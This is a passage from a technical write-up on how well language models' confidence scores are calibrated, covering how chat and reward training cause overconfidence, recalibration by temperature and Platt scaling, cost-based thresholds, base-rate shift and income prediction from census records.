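Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered without reasoning, even those with under a billion parameters. Many of the chat models weren't, and most of those were overconfident. The gap was especially wide on competition-level maths. Without written reasoning, the base versions of Qwen3 with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters had calibration errors of at most 0.031 on a smoothed form of the ECE, while the chat versions had errors of at least 0.49. A model would have an error of 0.49 if it gave its most common answer in 80% of replies but was right on only 31% of questions.

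To find out which stage of chat training harms calibration, the researchers compared three versions of Mistral-7B. The first was the base model. The second had also had *supervised fine-tuning*, which is further training on example conversations, still with cross-entropy loss. The third had had supervised fine-tuning and then *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected replies without a separate reward model. The DPO version was significantly miscalibrated, and the other two were better calibrated. Both fine-tuned versions started from the same base model, so differences in the original training text can't explain the result, but the comparison covers only one family of small models.

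### How reward training changes the probabilities

Reward training has a different optimum from cross-entropy training. In RLHF, the model tries to earn a high reward $R$ without moving too far from the model it started as, called the reference model. A setting called $\beta$ controls how strongly the software penalises movement. Mukobi, Chatain and colleagues (2023), in *SuperHF*, give the distribution that balances these aims best:

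$$p^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\; p_0(y \mid x)\; e^{R(x,y)/\beta}$$

Here $p_0$ is the reference model's probability for the reply $y$ to the prompt $x$, and $Z(x)$ makes the resulting probabilities sum to one. DPO aims at the same optimum with a different training method.

With only two possible labels, the formula multiplies the odds of the first by $e^{\Delta/\beta}$, where $\Delta$ is how much more reward the first label earns. Suppose the reference model gives "unsafe" 60% and "safe" 40%, and "unsafe" earns 1 more than "safe":

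| β | The odds grow by a factor of | New probability of "unsafe" |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.6 | 71% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 80% |
| 0.5 | 7.4 | 92% |
| 0.25 | 54.6 | 99% |

This calculation doesn't use the true frequency of unsafe posts. If 60% of such posts are unsafe, the reference model was calibrated and the trained model, at $\beta=0.5$, is overconfident by 32 points. If the reward had favoured "safe" by the same amount, the probability of "unsafe" would have fallen to 17%.

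Rewarding only correct labels doesn't solve the problem. Suppose a right label earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0, and the model can't tell the unsafe posts from the safe ones. "Unsafe" then earns 0.6 on average and "safe" earns 0.4, a difference of 0.2. At $\beta=0.5$ the probability of "unsafe" rises to 69%, and at $\beta=0.1$ it again reaches 92%. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the probability approaches 100%, which is how the ideal predictor in Wagner and Abend's coin example behaves. So even an entirely accurate reward can cause overconfidence. Reward training can also teach a model to tell the posts apart. Its accuracy then rises along with its confidence, and the gap between them may be smaller.

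The formula may also explain why a very simple correction worked for Kadavath and colleagues. They raised the temperature of their RLHF models to 2.5, and this largely repaired calibration on three different test sets. If replies that the reference model already finds likely also tend to earn more reward, reward training acts like a lower temperature. In the simplest case the reward equals the log-probability under the reference model, and the optimum is

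$$p^*(y \mid x) \propto p_0(y \mid x)^{\,1 + 1/\beta}$$

With $\beta = 2/3$, the exponent is 2.5, and a temperature of 2.5 would exactly reverse its effect. Real rewards are more complicated, and Kadavath and colleagues warn that more intensive training might distort the probabilities in ways that changing the temperature can't correct.

All of this describes the replies that the reward training covers, which are mostly chat replies, and doesn't by itself show that the probabilities of "A" and "B" on an exam question will move too. Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025) argue that they do in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*. They start from *preference collapse*, in which a model favours the preferred reply more strongly than the human raters did. If 60% of raters prefer one reply to another, the trained model may choose it almost every time. They observe that this pattern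 carries over to multiple-choice questions, where the model puts nearly all its probability on one option whether or not it is correct.

### Separating the training from the chat format

Researchers usually test base models with plain text and chat models with the chat template, so the format could be causing some of the overconfidence. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, separated the two by also running chat models without the template, as if they were base models. They did this for six pairs of base and chat models on the MMLU exam questions. In every condition the text just before the answer was "Answer:", which avoids most of the trouble with replies that open in prose. These are the expected calibration errors:

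| Model | Base model | Chat model, plain prompt | Chat model, chat template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 |

On average, chat training raised the ECE by 0.131 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the chat template added another 0.027. The template may not account for all of that 0.027, because the wording of the instructions differed slightly between the plain and chat prompts. For Llama 3.1 8B, training and the template raised the ECE by about the same amount, while for Qwen3 4B the template made almost no difference. The researchers trace part of the template's effect to a bias towards answers that appear as the model's own.

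Training raised the chat models' accuracy by 3.7 points on average, and the template added a further 1.1. But the Brier score got worse for all six pairs, so the gain in accuracy didn't make up for the excess confidence.

In each family the ECE rose more for the smaller model, but smaller models also make more errors, which raises the maximum possible ECE. An overconfident model's ECE can't exceed its error rate, which it reaches if it is certain of every answer. A model that is right 80% of the time can therefore have an ECE of at most 0.20. Dividing each chat model's ECE by its error rate removes most of the difference between sizes. With the plain prompt, the Llama models reach 38% and 37% of the maximum, the Gemma models 89% and 87%, and the Qwen3 models 79% and 63%. By this measure, the developer's training recipe seems to matter more than the number of parameters. With the template,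 Gemma 3 4B is right 58% of the time and has an ECE of 0.42, which is about the maximum for that accuracy.

The experiment can't show which part of chat training causes the overconfidence. "Chat training" here means everything the developer did after training the base model, usually supervised fine-tuning followed by one or more rounds of preference or reward training.

### Studies with different results

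In *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification*, Ganesh, Dozier and Seals (2026) tested 41 models of up to 9 billion parameters. They measured calibration on 500 requests to a voice assistant, which the models had to sort into 60 intents such as playing music. Among eight pairs of base and chat models, the chat version had the higher ECE in five and the lower ECE in three:

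| Model | Base model | Chat model |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.220 | 0.085 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.173 | 0.066 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.396 | 0.329 |

Llama 3.1 8B also appears in the MMLU experiment, where chat training made its calibration worse. So even for a single pair of models, chat training can improve or worsen calibration depending on the task and how researchers measure confidence.

Ganesh and colleagues measured confidence very differently. They let the models write freely and used the probability of the whole reply, without rescaling it over the permitted labels. They note that this score is sensitive to the length of the label. A label of five tokens with 90% at each would score only 59%, even if the model strongly preferred it to the alternatives. A base model may also keep writing after the label, which would lower the score further. If the base models' errors came partly from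 scores that were too low, training that made their replies shorter and more certain would reduce the ECE. We can't tell from the published averages whether this happened, but they do show that someone who uses whole-reply probabilities to sort requests can't assume the base model is better calibrated.

In *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2023) reach a different conclusion from the Mistral comparison about which training stage harms calibration. They trained LLaMA-7B in stages and measured its calibration on ordinary text, on facts from Wikipedia and on MMLU. Supervised fine-tuning generally made calibration worse. It did the most harm with examples from Alpaca, a set of instructions and responses generated by an OpenAI model, and less with examples written by volunteers. The Alpaca examples were much more alike than the volunteers' examples.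 Applying RLHF to the Alpaca-trained model did not make calibration significantly worse.

Supervised fine-tuning can worsen calibration even though it uses the same loss that keeps base models calibrated. That loss favours calibration only on the kind of text the model trains on, and only while the model is learning something that holds for new text. Zhu and colleagues trained models on a small set of examples for three passes, and in almost every run calibration got worse with each pass. On MMLU, the version trained on the volunteers' examples was better calibrated than the original LLaMA after one pass, but its calibration then got worse. Image classifiers have a similar problem. Nakkiran and colleagues point out that developers often keep training them after the loss on new images has begun to rise, because accuracy is still improving, whereas developers of language models watch the loss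 and stop before it rises.

The effect of RLHF may also have been mild partly because of how Zhu and colleagues ran it. To save computing power, they used LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small number of additional ones. LoRA limited the damage to calibration in their supervised experiments, and it could have done the same here. The model had also already lost much of its calibration before RLHF began.

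Mukobi and colleagues found that RLHF could even improve calibration slightly. They too started from LLaMA-7B and tested on MMLU, but they measured error as the mean squared distance between the model's calibration curve and perfect calibration. Applying RLHF directly to LLaMA reduced this error from 0.0212 to 0.0162, or from a typical gap of about 15 percentage points to 13. Applying it after supervised fine-tuning raised the error from 0.0081 to 0.0102, or from about 9 points to 10.

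The difference may come from how much reward each model gained. RLHF on plain LLaMA didn't raise reward significantly, so the formula would predict little tilting. The fine-tuned version gained far more reward, and its calibration got worse. These models are small and from 2023, and neither study trained them as heavily as developers train current chat models, so the large effects for Qwen3 and Gemma 3 are better evidence about the models people use now.

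### Training methods that restore calibration

One approach is to change the reward training itself. The method in *SuperHF* has the model write 16 replies to each prompt, picks the one with the highest reward, and trains the model on it with ordinary cross-entropy loss. Starting from the fine-tuned LLaMA, this method earned more reward than RLHF and lowered the calibration error from 0.0081 to 0.0050, so higher reward doesn't require worse calibration. Mukobi and colleagues suggest that the cross-entropy loss is the reason, though they didn't test this separately.

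The penalty for moving away from the reference model could be another reason, because SuperHF calculates it in the opposite direction. In RLHF the penalty is

$$\sum_y p(y) \ln \frac{p(y)}{p_0(y)}$$

If the reference model gives two labels 60% and 40%, the penalty for a model that gives the second label no probability is only $\ln(1/0.6) = 0.51$. SuperHF swaps $p$ and $p_0$, which makes that penalty infinite. This should discourage a model from ruling out answers to which the reference model gives some probability.

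Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cite a 2025 study which found that reward models often give higher scores to confident replies, correct or not. The researchers in that study adjusted the rewards to counter this.

Most users can't repeat a developer's reward training, so Xiao and colleagues start from the finished chat model. Their *calibration-aware fine-tuning* trains it further on questions from a particular field with known answers, such as medical exam questions, using cross-entropy loss on the correct letter. This restores the kind of penalty that kept the base model calibrated. The loss is large when the model puts 99% on a wrong letter but already small when it puts 90% on the right one, so training lowers confidence a lot on wrong answers and raises it only slightly on right ones. Across several models and alignment methods, the ECE fell from 14.2–20.1% to 2.4–6.5%.

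Continuing this training to improve accuracy can make the model overconfident again. Xiao and colleagues therefore add a term to the loss that measures miscalibration directly. The software sorts the training questions into bins by the model's confidence, works out how often the model is right in each bin, and moves the confidence in that bin towards that figure. It then repeats these steps.

They also argue that calibration and accuracy must conflict beyond a certain point. They call a model non-calibratable if it is more accurate than the most accurate model that could have an ECE of zero. But even such a model would have an ECE of zero if it gave every answer the same confidence score, equal to its overall accuracy. That score couldn't separate right answers from wrong ones, so the conflict is between accuracy and confidence scores that are both calibrated and useful.

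With enough reliably labeled posts, the forum's operator could use calibration-aware fine-tuning on an open model, but not on a model whose developer only lets users send prompts. Because the training teaches the model how often it is right on one kind of question, the operator would have to check calibration again after any large change in the policy or in what people post.

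## Can overconfident probabilities still support good decisions?

Overconfident probabilities can still support good decisions, as long as right answers tend to score higher than wrong ones. The forum's operator could label some posts, see that most of the model's mistakes score below 0.97, and send everything below that figure to a moderator. This works even if verdicts scored 0.97 are right only 80% of the time. Overconfidence does harm when someone treats the score as a probability, for example by comparing it with a threshold calculated from how bad each kind of mistake would be.

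### Ranking without calibration

Plaut and colleagues tested chat models from several families, including Llama, Mistral and OpenAI's GPT, on five sets of multiple-choice questions covering school science (ARC-Challenge), everyday situations (HellaSwag), exam subjects (MMLU), popular misconceptions (TruthfulQA) and ambiguous pronouns (WinoGrande). They used two differently worded prompts requesting a letter with no explanation, and took the probability of the letter the model gave as its confidence score. They used up to 6,000 questions per set and nearly 600,000 prompts in total.

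Most of the models were clearly overconfident, and the more accurate ones weren't reliably better calibrated. The correlation between a model's accuracy and its calibration error was −0.21, too weak to distinguish from zero. The correlation between accuracy and AUROC was 0.83, so the scores of more accurate models usually separated right answers from wrong ones much better:

| Chat model | Accuracy | AUROC |
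|---|---|---|
| Falcon 7B | 29.1% | 0.518 |
| Llama 3 8B | 58.6% | 0.712 |
| SOLAR 10.7B | 67.2% | 0.599 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 67.3% | 0.757 |
| Llama 3 70B | 78.4% | 0.817 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 86.6% | 0.855 |

Accuracy is only a rough guide to how well a particular model's scores identify its mistakes. SOLAR 10.7B and GPT-3.5 Turbo were equally accurate, but SOLAR's scores were much less useful for this. The type of question matters too. The average AUROC was 0.579 on the pronoun questions and 0.666 to 0.719 on the other four sets, although accuracy on the pronoun questions wasn't unusually low.

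Plaut and colleagues expect ranking to keep improving as models become more capable, but not calibration. The evidence about calibration is weaker. With 14 models, a correlation of −0.21 has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.67 to 0.36, so the experiment could have missed a fairly strong link between capability and calibration. Some link must also appear eventually as models make fewer errors, because an overconfident model's calibration error can't exceed its error rate, which was 13.4% for GPT-4 Turbo.

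These figures date from October 2024, and all 14 models are now more than two years old. Plaut and colleagues' 2025 journal version covers 15 models and reaches the same conclusions.

### Declining to answer

The same experiment tested whether the scores could decide when to leave a question unanswered. A right answer earned 1 point, no answer earned 0, and a wrong answer cost either 1 or 2 points. For each model, the researchers took 20 random questions with known answers and found the threshold that would have scored best on them. They then discarded every answer whose probability fell below that threshold. These are the results with the 2-point penalty, on a scale where 100 means that every answer was right:

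| Chat model | Answering everything | Using the threshold | Answers discarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 60.0 | 65.2 | 9.6% |
| Llama 3 70B | 35.2 | 46.5 | 42.4% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1.7 | 27.0 | 61.2% |
| Llama 2 7B | −78.5 | −6.6 | 87.3% |

Llama 2 7B gained the most from the threshold, but discarding all of its answers would have given a higher score of 0. For the other three models, the threshold beat both answering everything and answering nothing, so their confidence scores carried useful information. The gains were smaller with the 1-point penalty. GPT-4 Turbo went from 73.3 to 73.6, and Llama 3 70B's threshold discarded nothing.

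On average, setting the threshold with 20 questions worked almost as well as setting it with half of all the questions. But a sample that small can produce a bad threshold for a particular task. Mistral 7B answered 71% of the school science questions correctly, yet its threshold discarded 40% of its answers and lowered its score under the 1-point penalty from 41.9 to 35.2.

An operator can also let the model decide when to abstain. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) gave recent reasoning models, including Gemini 3 Flash, that option. In all 16 combinations of model and dataset, the models abstained more often on questions they had previously got wrong. But the overall abstention rate ranged from 4% to 46%, and an operator can't set it directly, as they could with a threshold.

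### Newer evidence

Ren, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction*, found a similar pattern with GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and two small open models. They turned rows from 31 tables on medicine, finance and other subjects into text and asked a two-answer question about each row. Often the row did not contain enough information to settle the answer. GPT-4o mini's median ECE was 0.24. On many tables its confidence still helped to pick out errors, with AUROCs of up to about 0.9, and it helped most where the model predicted the outcome well. On the worst tables the AUROC was around 0.4, so a confidence threshold would tend to keep the wrong answers.

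GPT-4o also did well in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026). It answered 63.7% of four-option questions correctly. After a correction for overconfidence, the correlation between its confidence and its error rate on separate questions was −0.97, measured across groups of questions with similar confidence. Averaging within groups hides most of the variation between individual questions, so such a strong correlation doesn't mean that the confidence score reliably shows whether a particular answer is correct.

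Two larger comparisons are less encouraging. *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (Tao, Dong and colleagues, 2025) tested 80 models on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Calibration error and AUROC had little correlation, and some very accurate models, such as GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.1 405B, did poorly on both. This seems to contradict the trend among the older models. But Tao and colleagues averaged the log-probabilities of every token in the reply, including brief reasoning, so their score may depend more on how predictable the wording is than on the probability of the label.

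Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails*, examined label probabilities for up to 20 open models. In most model families, though not Mistral's, chat training pushed nearly all the probability onto one label, so the scores were almost the same for every question. Müller and colleagues conclude that thresholds on such scores no longer mean much, and they warn that a low ECE can hide the problem.

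Their analysis focuses on calibration, though, and scores that look identical on a plot may still rank examples in a useful order. Probabilities of 0.999 and 0.99999 both round to 100%, but their log-odds are 6.9 and 11.5. An operator who wants to rank examples by such scores should keep the log-probabilities unrounded.

### Correcting the scores with labelled examples

Some decisions need a real probability, and two simple formulas can often bring an overconfident score closer to one. Both start from the log-odds of the score, $z = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, and use the function $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$, which turns log-odds back into a probability. *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration* (2026) writes them in this form:

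$$p_{\text{temperature}} = \sigma\!\left(\frac{z}{T}\right) \qquad\qquad p_{\text{Platt}} = \sigma(az + b)$$

*Temperature scaling* fits one number, $T$, and *Platt scaling* fits two, $a$ and $b$. The operator labels some posts and picks the values that minimize cross-entropy loss on them. With more than two labels, temperature scaling uses the same formula as the sampling temperature, but it changes only the score the operator sees.

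With a temperature of 2.5, a score of 0.99 for "unsafe" becomes 0.86, because dividing its log-odds of 4.60 by 2.5 gives 1.84. A score of 0.90 becomes 0.71, and 0.50 stays the same. The same temperature largely corrected the calibration of Kadavath and colleagues' early RLHF models on three test sets, which suggests that one correction can sometimes serve several tasks, at least for one developer's models.

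Temperature scaling cannot move a score from one side of 50% to the other, which matters because Ren and colleagues found that the scores for many tables were consistently too high or consistently too low. Suppose only 30% of the posts that score 0.9 for "unsafe" are unsafe. Temperature scaling can lower that score towards 0.5 but never below it. Platt scaling can lower it to 0.3, for example with $a=1$ and $b=-3.04$, because $b$ shifts the log-odds of every post in the same direction. In a test of token probabilities on code-revision tasks, *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision* (2026) found Platt scaling consistently competitive with the alternatives.

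Neither formula can fix a bad ranking of two-label scores. If $T$ and $a$ are positive, the posts stay in the same order, so the AUROC doesn't change. For the ten invented verdicts from the first section, a temperature of 2.5 lowers the average confidence from 83% to 69%, close to the 70% that are right, and improves the Brier score from 0.240 to 0.212. But the AUROC is still 0.62, and the wrong verdict that scored 0.97 still ranks third from the top.

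*Self-Reported Confidence of Large Language Models in Gastroenterology* (2025) found that stated confidence ranked answers weakly on medical questions, with an AUROC below 0.7 for all 48 models. Rescaling could make those percentages more realistic, but it wouldn't make the wrong answers easier to find.

With three or more labels, temperature scaling still never changes a post's most likely label, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) points out, but it can change how two posts rank by their top scores. Suppose one post has label probabilities of 0.60, 0.20 and 0.20, and another has 0.58, 0.41 and 0.01. At a temperature of 2.5, the top scores become 0.44 and 0.48, so the second post now ranks above the first. Such changes may raise or lower the AUROC slightly.

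### Turning costs into a threshold

Suppose hiding a harmless post costs $C_{fp}$ (the cost of a false positive) and leaving a threat online costs $C_{fn}$ (a false negative). If the chance that a post is a threat is $p$, hiding it has an expected cost of $(1-p)\,C_{fp}$ and leaving it up has an expected cost of $p\,C_{fn}$. Hiding is cheaper when

$$(1-p)\,C_{fp} < p\,C_{fn} \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p > \frac{C_{fp}}{C_{fp}+C_{fn}}$$

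If the costs are 1 and 9, the operator should hide every post with more than a 10% chance of being a threat.

The formula works only if $p$ is a real probability. Suppose the operator's scores are overconfident and a temperature of 2.5 would correct them exactly, but the operator uses the raw scores. A post with a raw score of 0.01 has a 14% chance of being a threat, and the rule leaves it up. About 14 of every 100 such posts are threats, so leaving all 100 up costs $14 \times 9 = 126$. Hiding all 100 would have cost 86. The right cut-off for the raw score is about 0.004, which is 1/25 of the one the operator used.

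The operator could find this cut-off without correcting the scores, by trying different values on labelled posts and keeping the one with the lowest total cost. Corrected scores are more convenient if the costs change later, because the formula gives the new cut-off directly.

Khan and Misri (2026), in *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon*, compared correcting a model's probabilities with changing the cut-offs applied to them. They tested Laya, a model that returns a probability for each option without writing any text, and wanted it to answer as many questions as possible with an error rate of about 10%. With a single cut-off on the original scores, it answered only 6.9% of them. After a separate temperature correction for each type of question, a single cut-off let it answer 46.3%. Keeping the original scores but giving each type its own cut-off let it answer 45.4%, so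 most of the gain came from treating the types separately. The questions were synthetic and labelled by another language model, so the percentages may not carry over to real use.

### When the base rate changes

A correction can also fail because the mix of posts has changed. To save time, the operator might fit the temperature on a labelled set in which half the posts are threats, although only 5% of the posts on the forum are. If threats look the same in both places, and so do harmless posts, Bayes' rule gives the adjustment:

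$$P_{\text{new}}(y \mid x) \;\propto\; P_{\text{old}}(y \mid x)\,\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(y)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y)}$$

Here $\pi(y)$ is the share of posts with label $y$. With two labels, the formula multiplies the odds of "unsafe" by a fixed factor, in this case $(0.05/0.95)/(0.5/0.5)$, or about 0.053. If a temperature of 2.5 was exactly right for the labelled set, the results are:

| Raw score for "unsafe" | Corrected for the labelled set | Actual chance on the forum |
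|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | 0.94 | 0.45 |
| 0.99 | 0.86 | 0.25 |
| 0.90 | 0.71 | 0.11 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| 0.10 | 0.29 | 0.02 |

With costs of 1 and 9, the operator should now hide posts with a raw score above about 0.87, whereas the right cut-off on the labelled set was 0.004. An operator who kept the old cut-off would hide many harmless posts.

Smaller changes in the label mix do less damage. Iqbal, Nasim and Saleem (2026), in *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets*, resampled five labelled datasets to change how common each label was. The models they tested included Jev, a commercial model that, like Laya, returns probabilities for a list of options. They set a threshold that accepted about 80% of Jev's answers. Under moderate changes in the mix, the error rate among accepted answers on financial news rose only from 20.5% to 20.9% on average. Stronger changes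 had larger effects, raising the ECE of Qwen3.5-4B, read from its answer letters with reasoning switched off, by 3.9 percentage points on the same dataset.

Temperature scaling made the scores more sensitive to these changes. In 31 of 35 combinations of system and dataset, the ECE rose more with temperature scaling than without it. The scaled scores could still be better overall, since they often started from a lower ECE.

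An operator who doesn't know the new base rate can estimate it from unlabelled posts. The software starts with the model's average prediction on earlier posts, adjusts the scores of the new posts with the formula, and uses the average of the adjusted scores as its next estimate. It repeats this until the estimate stops changing. On a hate-speech dataset, the procedure lowered Jev's average ECE under shift only slightly, from 0.271 to 0.254. A method that also used labelled examples to correct the scores lowered it to 0.071. So most of the error came from poor calibration that predated the shift, and correcting it requires labelled examples.

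Using the true base rate doesn't help if the scores don't separate the labels. *MASH-Bench* (2026) applied the formula, with the actual share of each risk level, to classifiers of mass-shooting risk on data from a new source. The classifiers still identified none of the highest-risk cases.

### How many labels, and from where

Fitting a correction takes few labels. Khan and Misri found that temperature scaling came close to its best result with 10 labelled items per type of question, while Platt scaling needed about 20. More flexible methods, which learn a separate correction for each range of scores, needed 40 to 80. With 320 items per type, Platt scaling had the lowest error.

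Checking whether the correction works takes many more examples. In *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (2026), a test with 164 answers was too small to show which of several confidence methods ranked answers best. Its margins of error were about eight times as wide as those from a test with 10,541 answers, as expected, since margins shrink with the square root of the sample size. Rare labels make checking harder. If 5% of posts are threats, 400 random posts contain about 20 threats, too few for the operator to estimate the share of missed threats precisely.

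The labelled posts should also come from the population where the operator will use the scores. Khan and Misri's corrections roughly halved Laya's average error across question types, from 0.143 to 0.073, when the test items came from the same datasets as the fitting items. When they left a whole dataset out of the fitting and tested on it, the error was 0.099. In the same comparison on 33 versions of the model, correction helped 31 when the datasets were shared but only 21 when the test dataset was left out of the fitting.

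Using a single temperature for all of Laya's questions raised the overall ECE from 0.073 to 0.173. The model was overconfident with twelve options and slightly underconfident with three to five, so no single temperature could correct both. Iqbal and colleagues found even larger differences between tasks. Qwen3.5-9B had an ECE of 0.020 when sorting requests to an assistant and 0.340 on hate speech.

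Changing the prompt can also invalidate a correction. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) kept the answers of five open models fixed and varied the text before them. This changed both the calibration and the ranking of the token probabilities, and most of the effect came from the wording of the instruction. If the forum's operator rewrites the policy in the prompt, the old temperature and threshold both need checking on fresh posts.

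### Rescaling stated percentages

The same formulas work on percentages that a model writes out, but these also need checking. In *ConfidenceBench* (2026), the most accurate of 15 models did not have the best-calibrated stated confidence. If the model states a single confidence in a yes-or-no verdict, the operator can compute the log-odds and proceed as before. More care is needed when the model states a percentage for every label.

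Wang, Szarvas and colleagues (2024), in *Calibrating Verbalized Probabilities for Large Language Models*, asked two Claude models and Mixtral for such distributions on film reviews (2 labels), emotions (6) and requests to a voice assistant (60). They warn against putting the stated probabilities directly into the usual temperature-scaling software, which is designed for logits. The software applies a softmax, which flattens numbers that are already probabilities. A stated 99% and 1% become 73% and 27%, and with 60 labels, a stated 100% becomes 4.4%. The fitting procedure then has to undo the flattening. On the film reviews, the fitted temperature was 0.31, which would normally suggest that the scores were underconfident, although they were overconfident.

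The remedy is to take the logarithm of each stated probability and use the results as logits for temperature scaling. This lowered Mixtral's ECE on emotions from 16.9% to 4.9%, and Claude 2's on the assistant requests from 14.5% to 7.2%. A lower ECE didn't always mean better probabilities overall. For Claude 3 on emotions, the ECE fell from 7.8% to 3.9%, but the cross-entropy loss rose from 2.11 to 2.30.

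Stated distributions also don't always sum to one. With 60 labels, only 58% of Mixtral's did. The softmax corrects this, but it can't handle a stated probability of zero, which has no finite logarithm, so the operator has to replace each zero with a small number. Jev's probabilities contain zeros too, because its interface rounds them to two decimals, and Iqbal and colleagues found that the choice of replacement value could change Jev's ECE after temperature scaling by up to 3.1 percentage points. Rescaling also can't separate posts that received the same percentage, and such ties are common because models tend to state only a few distinct values.

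## How do the scores behave when the outcome itself is uncertain or disputed?

A chat model's label probabilities tend to stay close to 0 or 1 even when the available information doesn't determine the answer. Exam questions don't reveal this fault, because each has one right answer, and a model that can answer correctly should give that answer a probability near 1. In risk prediction, people with the same recorded details have different outcomes, and in content moderation, moderators disagree about the same post, so a good score for either task must often be near the middle of the range.

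### Why certainty costs more outside exams

An overconfident model's ECE must eventually fall as it makes fewer errors on an exam, but in risk prediction some errors remain however much a model learns. Cruz and colleagues trained XGBoost, a standard method for learning from tables, on 1.5 million US census records to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. It was right for 82% of people, and its probabilities matched the actual frequencies almost perfectly. A model that made the same yes-or-no predictions but gave each one a probability of 0 or 1 would be just as accurate but have an ECE of 0.18.

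Statisticians call uncertainty *aleatoric* when it lies in the outcome and *epistemic* when it comes from a lack of knowledge. *Query-Level Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (2025) counts uncertainty from ambiguous inputs and conflicting annotations as aleatoric, since more training would not remove it. The boundary depends on what information we take as given. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) gives the example of a coin toss, which is normally random but would be easier to predict if we knew the coin's exact physical state. Similarly, a person's income is very uncertain given only their birthplace, but less so given their occupation and working hours.

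Once the information is fixed, the Brier score separates the two kinds. If a share $p$ of people with the same details have the outcome, and the model gives all of them the score $s$, the expected squared error is

$$p(1-s)^2 + (1-p)s^2 = (s-p)^2 + p(1-p)$$

No model that sees only those details can reduce the last term. It is zero for an exam question, where $p$ is 0 or 1, and 0.24 when $p$ is 0.6. A score of 0.6 adds nothing to that 0.24, while a score of 0.99 adds 0.15.

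### Predicting income from census records

Cruz and colleagues tested eight pairs of base and chat models, plus GPT-4o mini, on data from 160,000 people in a 2018 census survey. Each prompt listed ten facts about a person, such as age, occupation and weekly hours, and asked whether their income was above or below $50,000. About 37% earned more than that. They recorded the probabilities of the two answer letters and, in a separate run, asked for the probability as a number, starting the answer with "0." and letting the model supply two digits.

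| Model | ECE, letters | ECE, number | AUROC, letters | AUROC, number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.24 | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3 70B, base | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| Llama 3 70B, chat | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Mixtral 8x22B, base | 0.17 | 0.13 | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| Mixtral 8x22B, chat | 0.21 | 0.11 | 0.85 | 0.84 |

For comparison, XGBoost had an ECE of 0.00 and an AUROC of 0.90, and logistic regression, a simpler statistical method, had 0.03 and 0.79. Without any training on the task, most of the language models ranked people better than logistic regression did, but their letter probabilities were far worse calibrated.

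The base models' scores bunched around 0.5, while the chat models' scores were often near 0 or 1, as chat training would suggest. With Llama 3 70B, the base version's average confidence was 7 points below its accuracy and the chat version's was 22 points above. The ECE doesn't show whether a model is overconfident or underconfident, so it can be almost the same for both versions, as with Mixtral 8x7B (0.17 and 0.16). The base version of Gemma 2B had the lowest ECE for letter probabilities, 0.14, but it was right for only 45% of people. Answering "below $50,000" every time would have been right for 63%.

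The researchers also varied how much evidence they gave Mixtral 8x7B, starting with only a person's birthplace and race and then adding two more facts at a time. Both the base and chat versions were less confident with less evidence, so the scores still depended on it somewhat after chat training. But across these tests the standard deviation of the chat version's scores was between 0.16 and 0.41, compared with 0.02 to 0.06 for the base version. Birthplace and race reveal little about income, so a calibrated model given only those facts would give most people a score not far from 0.37.

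Asking for a number improved calibration for most of the chat models, but GPT-4o mini's expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.05 was its best result on five census questions. Its ECE on the other four was 0.10 for public health insurance, 0.15 for commuting time, 0.22 for moving house and 0.23 for employment.

When prompted for a numeric probability of moving house, the chat version of Llama 3 70B had an ECE of only 0.05, but its AUROC was 0.52 and its Brier score was 0.20. Giving everyone the base rate would have done about as well. XGBoost reached an AUROC of 0.74 on the same question, so the records contained useful information.

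### Groups within the population

A score can be calibrated overall and still be wrong for particular groups. Cruz and colleagues compared people of different races who had the same actual chance of a high income. The chat version of Mixtral 8x22B scored Black people 0.17 lower on average than Asian people, and the chat version of Yi 34B scored them 0.13 lower. If a lender used these scores, Black applicants would need a higher actual chance of a high income than Asian applicants to pass the same cut-off.

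Those two models had the largest gaps, and some base models favoured Black people instead. The shape of the score distribution may explain part of this. Suppose 30% of one group and 50% of another earn more than $50,000. A model that scores everyone near 0.4 overestimates the first group by about 10 points and underestimates the second by about 10. A model that gives likely high earners scores close to 1 tends to do the reverse.

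Deleting race from the prompt probably wouldn't close the gaps. When the researchers shuffled one fact at a time between people, shuffling race reduced the models' AUROC less than shuffling any other fact did.

Good results on one question also don't guarantee good results on another about the same people. Ren and colleagues tested GPT-4o mini on 31 tables and also had it predict other columns in each table. Only 19% of the variance in AUROC was between tables, and the rest was between questions within a table. The distribution of a model's scores on unlabelled cases was a better guide to its performance than its own estimate of how well it would do, which was unreliable.

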